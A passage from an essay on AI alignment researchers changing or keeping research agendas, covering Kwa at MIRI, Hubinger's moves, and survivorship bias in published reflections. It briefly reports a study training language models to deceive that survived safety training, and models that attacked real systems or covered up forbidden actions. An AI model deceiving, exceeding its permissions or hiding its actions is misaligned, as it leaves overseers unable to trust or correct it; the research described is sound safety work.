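Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. If they met five days that week, that averaged more than three hours a week, more than many MATS mentors offer. But the team could work in the wrong direction for five weeks before the next meeting, and Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week. Soares also held back most of his detailed models because he thought they could help people build more powerful AI. Kwa thinks the team learned to disagree with Soares less because he looked so distressed when someone seemed to misunderstand him.

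In about March 2023 Kwa realized that the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, and he cut his time on it to a quarter. He left in September, shortly after the team talked to Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems with their research that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain.

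Kwa did learn to think more concretely about how a mind might work, which was the main skill Soares was trying to teach. He wanted his next problems to be tractable and "clean in a computer science way". According to his METR staff profile, *Thomas Kwa*, he did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR. ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas* lists a 2024 paper on how training can go wrong when a reward signal occasionally contains huge errors, and a 2025 paper that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete. The 2024 paper is close to the questions about optimization that still interested him when he left MIRI.

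A commenter under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* disputed many of his claims and defended early conceptual work, but agreed that it was reasonable for someone who hadn't found it useful to move to more concrete problems. One frustrating year is weak evidence against the agenda because the team was very inexperienced. One member had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience.

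### Hubinger keeps his question

Evan Hubinger has changed employers twice without giving up his main question. In 2019 he finished an internship with Christiano at OpenAI and moved to MIRI. Hubinger (2019) wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his beliefs about AI safety hadn't changed substantively and that he would keep working on inner alignment, the problem of making sure a system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. He chose MIRI because he thought it would be the easiest place to continue. MIRI normally kept its research private but agreed to let him publish.

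Hubinger moved to Anthropic in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023), he again reported no substantive change in his beliefs, and he expected that being closer to current models would improve both his theoretical and his empirical work. He later started a team whose job, according to *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, is to show by experiment how the company's alignment strategies could fail. For its first big project, researchers tested a theoretical worry about inner alignment by training language models to deceive people, and found that the deception survived safety training.

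Hubinger was less attached to particular plans. In 2019 he wanted to solve inner alignment for amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising a strong AI with help from many copies of a weaker one. By 2023 he was working on a different agenda, about AI systems that only make predictions. He warned that he might drop it too, as he had dropped the last big agenda he wrote up.

Hubinger has also kept his worries about future AI, although he thinks well of some current models. In 2025 he wrote that, if he had to choose, he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's values on reflection over a typical human's. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, by then the company's alignment science lead,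 replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Working there evidently hadn't ended his worries, but it could have changed his views in ways he didn't notice, as Ngo thinks working at OpenAI changed his own.

Researchers can take a question to a new job more easily than a method. A researcher who wants to know how to tell when a model is lying can keep working on that question after a better tool replaces her detector. If she thinks of her work as improving that kind of detector, she may have nothing left to do.

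### When the mentor changes course

Mentors and organizations leave agendas too. In 2024, after Kwa had left, MIRI announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would turn from technical research toward policy and public outreach. One reader agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problems in time, but wondered whether people who had joined MIRI for their technical knowledge could switch to work that might need quite different skills.

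A year after Soares and Yudkowsky published their book on the danger of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reported that the book had been an instant bestseller and that a congressman had held it up in Congress. An apprentice who had learned from Soares how to think about agents could still have used that skill to explain the danger to other people, but would have needed someone else to comment on new theorems and perhaps someone else to fund work on them.

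Anthropic's interpretability team made a smaller change in 2026, largely because of newer models. Lindsey writes that models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch less misbehavior by reading it. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need interpretability tools to find out what the models were "thinking" in these cases.

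Kola Ayonrinde's J++ lens, which reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, may be more useful under the team's new priorities than under its old ones. Someone who had spent the same months getting slightly closer to a full description of a model would keep the code and the experience, but might struggle to justify continuing. Before starting a project, Ruth could ask her mentor who would use the result if the team's priorities changed.

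### Why some people noticed sooner

Kwa needed about six months to see that his project was in trouble, which is also how long Ruth needs to recognize a bad agenda in the simple model. Turner spent about four years on impact measures, longer than the 36 months Ruth may have. He may have stayed longer partly because he kept succeeding, whereas Kwa's team kept failing. Turner enjoyed finishing theorems, and each one felt like progress whether or not it helped with alignment. Nanda's team had a similar problem in 2024, when their reconstruction scores improved but they learned little from them about whether the tool was useful.

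Kwa and Turner also needed other people's help to leave their first agendas. Shlegeris saw problems that Kwa's team had missed for a year, and Pope gave Turner an alternative he could believe in. Nanda relied more on experiments that could prove his predictions wrong. If Ruth worked in interpretability, she could do the same by writing down what her detector should be able to do in three months that a simpler one can't. In agent foundations she would have fewer experiments to rely on, so she would need a critic from outside the team more.

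Kwa would probably have benefited most from surveying the field before joining. He had hoped Soares understood dangers that others were neglecting, but later learned that ARC was already thinking about them. He might have found this out from a few conversations beforehand, and Shlegeris could have raised at least some of his objections then. Kwa might still have joined to learn from Soares, but with less hope of a breakthrough.

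The evidence from Nanda and Turner is less favorable to surveys. Nanda tried three kinds of research before he chose interpretability, and he still needed several years in the field to give up on full understanding. Turner used reading as an excuse to avoid the harder exercise that Filan had suggested. He would probably have learned more in 2019 by trying to draw the whole problem, even if he did it badly.

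One researcher surveyed the field systematically, spending about a month on each topic. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* describes the month on impact measures and power-seeking, when the researcher could also question Turner himself. The aim was to learn enough to have a constructive conversation and follow later work, without mastering the subject. Someone who did this could have asked Turner good questions about his assumptions, but could hardly have learned from him that the agenda was a mistake, because he hadn't yet admitted it to himself.

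### Who writes about leaving

People who leave an agenda and write about it are not a fair sample of researchers. Suppose 100 people train in an agenda and 20 of them leave. If half of those who leave publish an account, but only 4 of the 80 who stay do, a reader will find 14 accounts, 10 of them about leaving, and could easily conclude, mistakenly, that most people leave.

Turner, Kwa and Hubinger also ended up in good jobs, at Google DeepMind, METR and Anthropic. Someone who left an agenda, failed to find another alignment job and went back to ordinary software engineering is less likely to publish a reflection on the experience, and other researchers are less likely to read it if they do.

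People also tend to write soon after a change, when the new direction looks best. Turner was very hopeful about shard theory in his 2022 essay, and by the end of that year he had moved on to experiments. Kwa chose interpretability and control partly because he saw "an explosion of really good work" there. That is a sensible reason to join an area, but many other people were moving the same way, and someone who leaves a mentor's agenda can end up deferring to others instead.

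MATS could get a fairer picture by asking all 120 fellows in one cohort, two years after the program, whether they still believe in their first mentor's agenda, what last made them doubt it, and what they did about the doubt. Answers from people who had doubts but stayed with the agenda would be especially useful, since they rarely write about their doubts.
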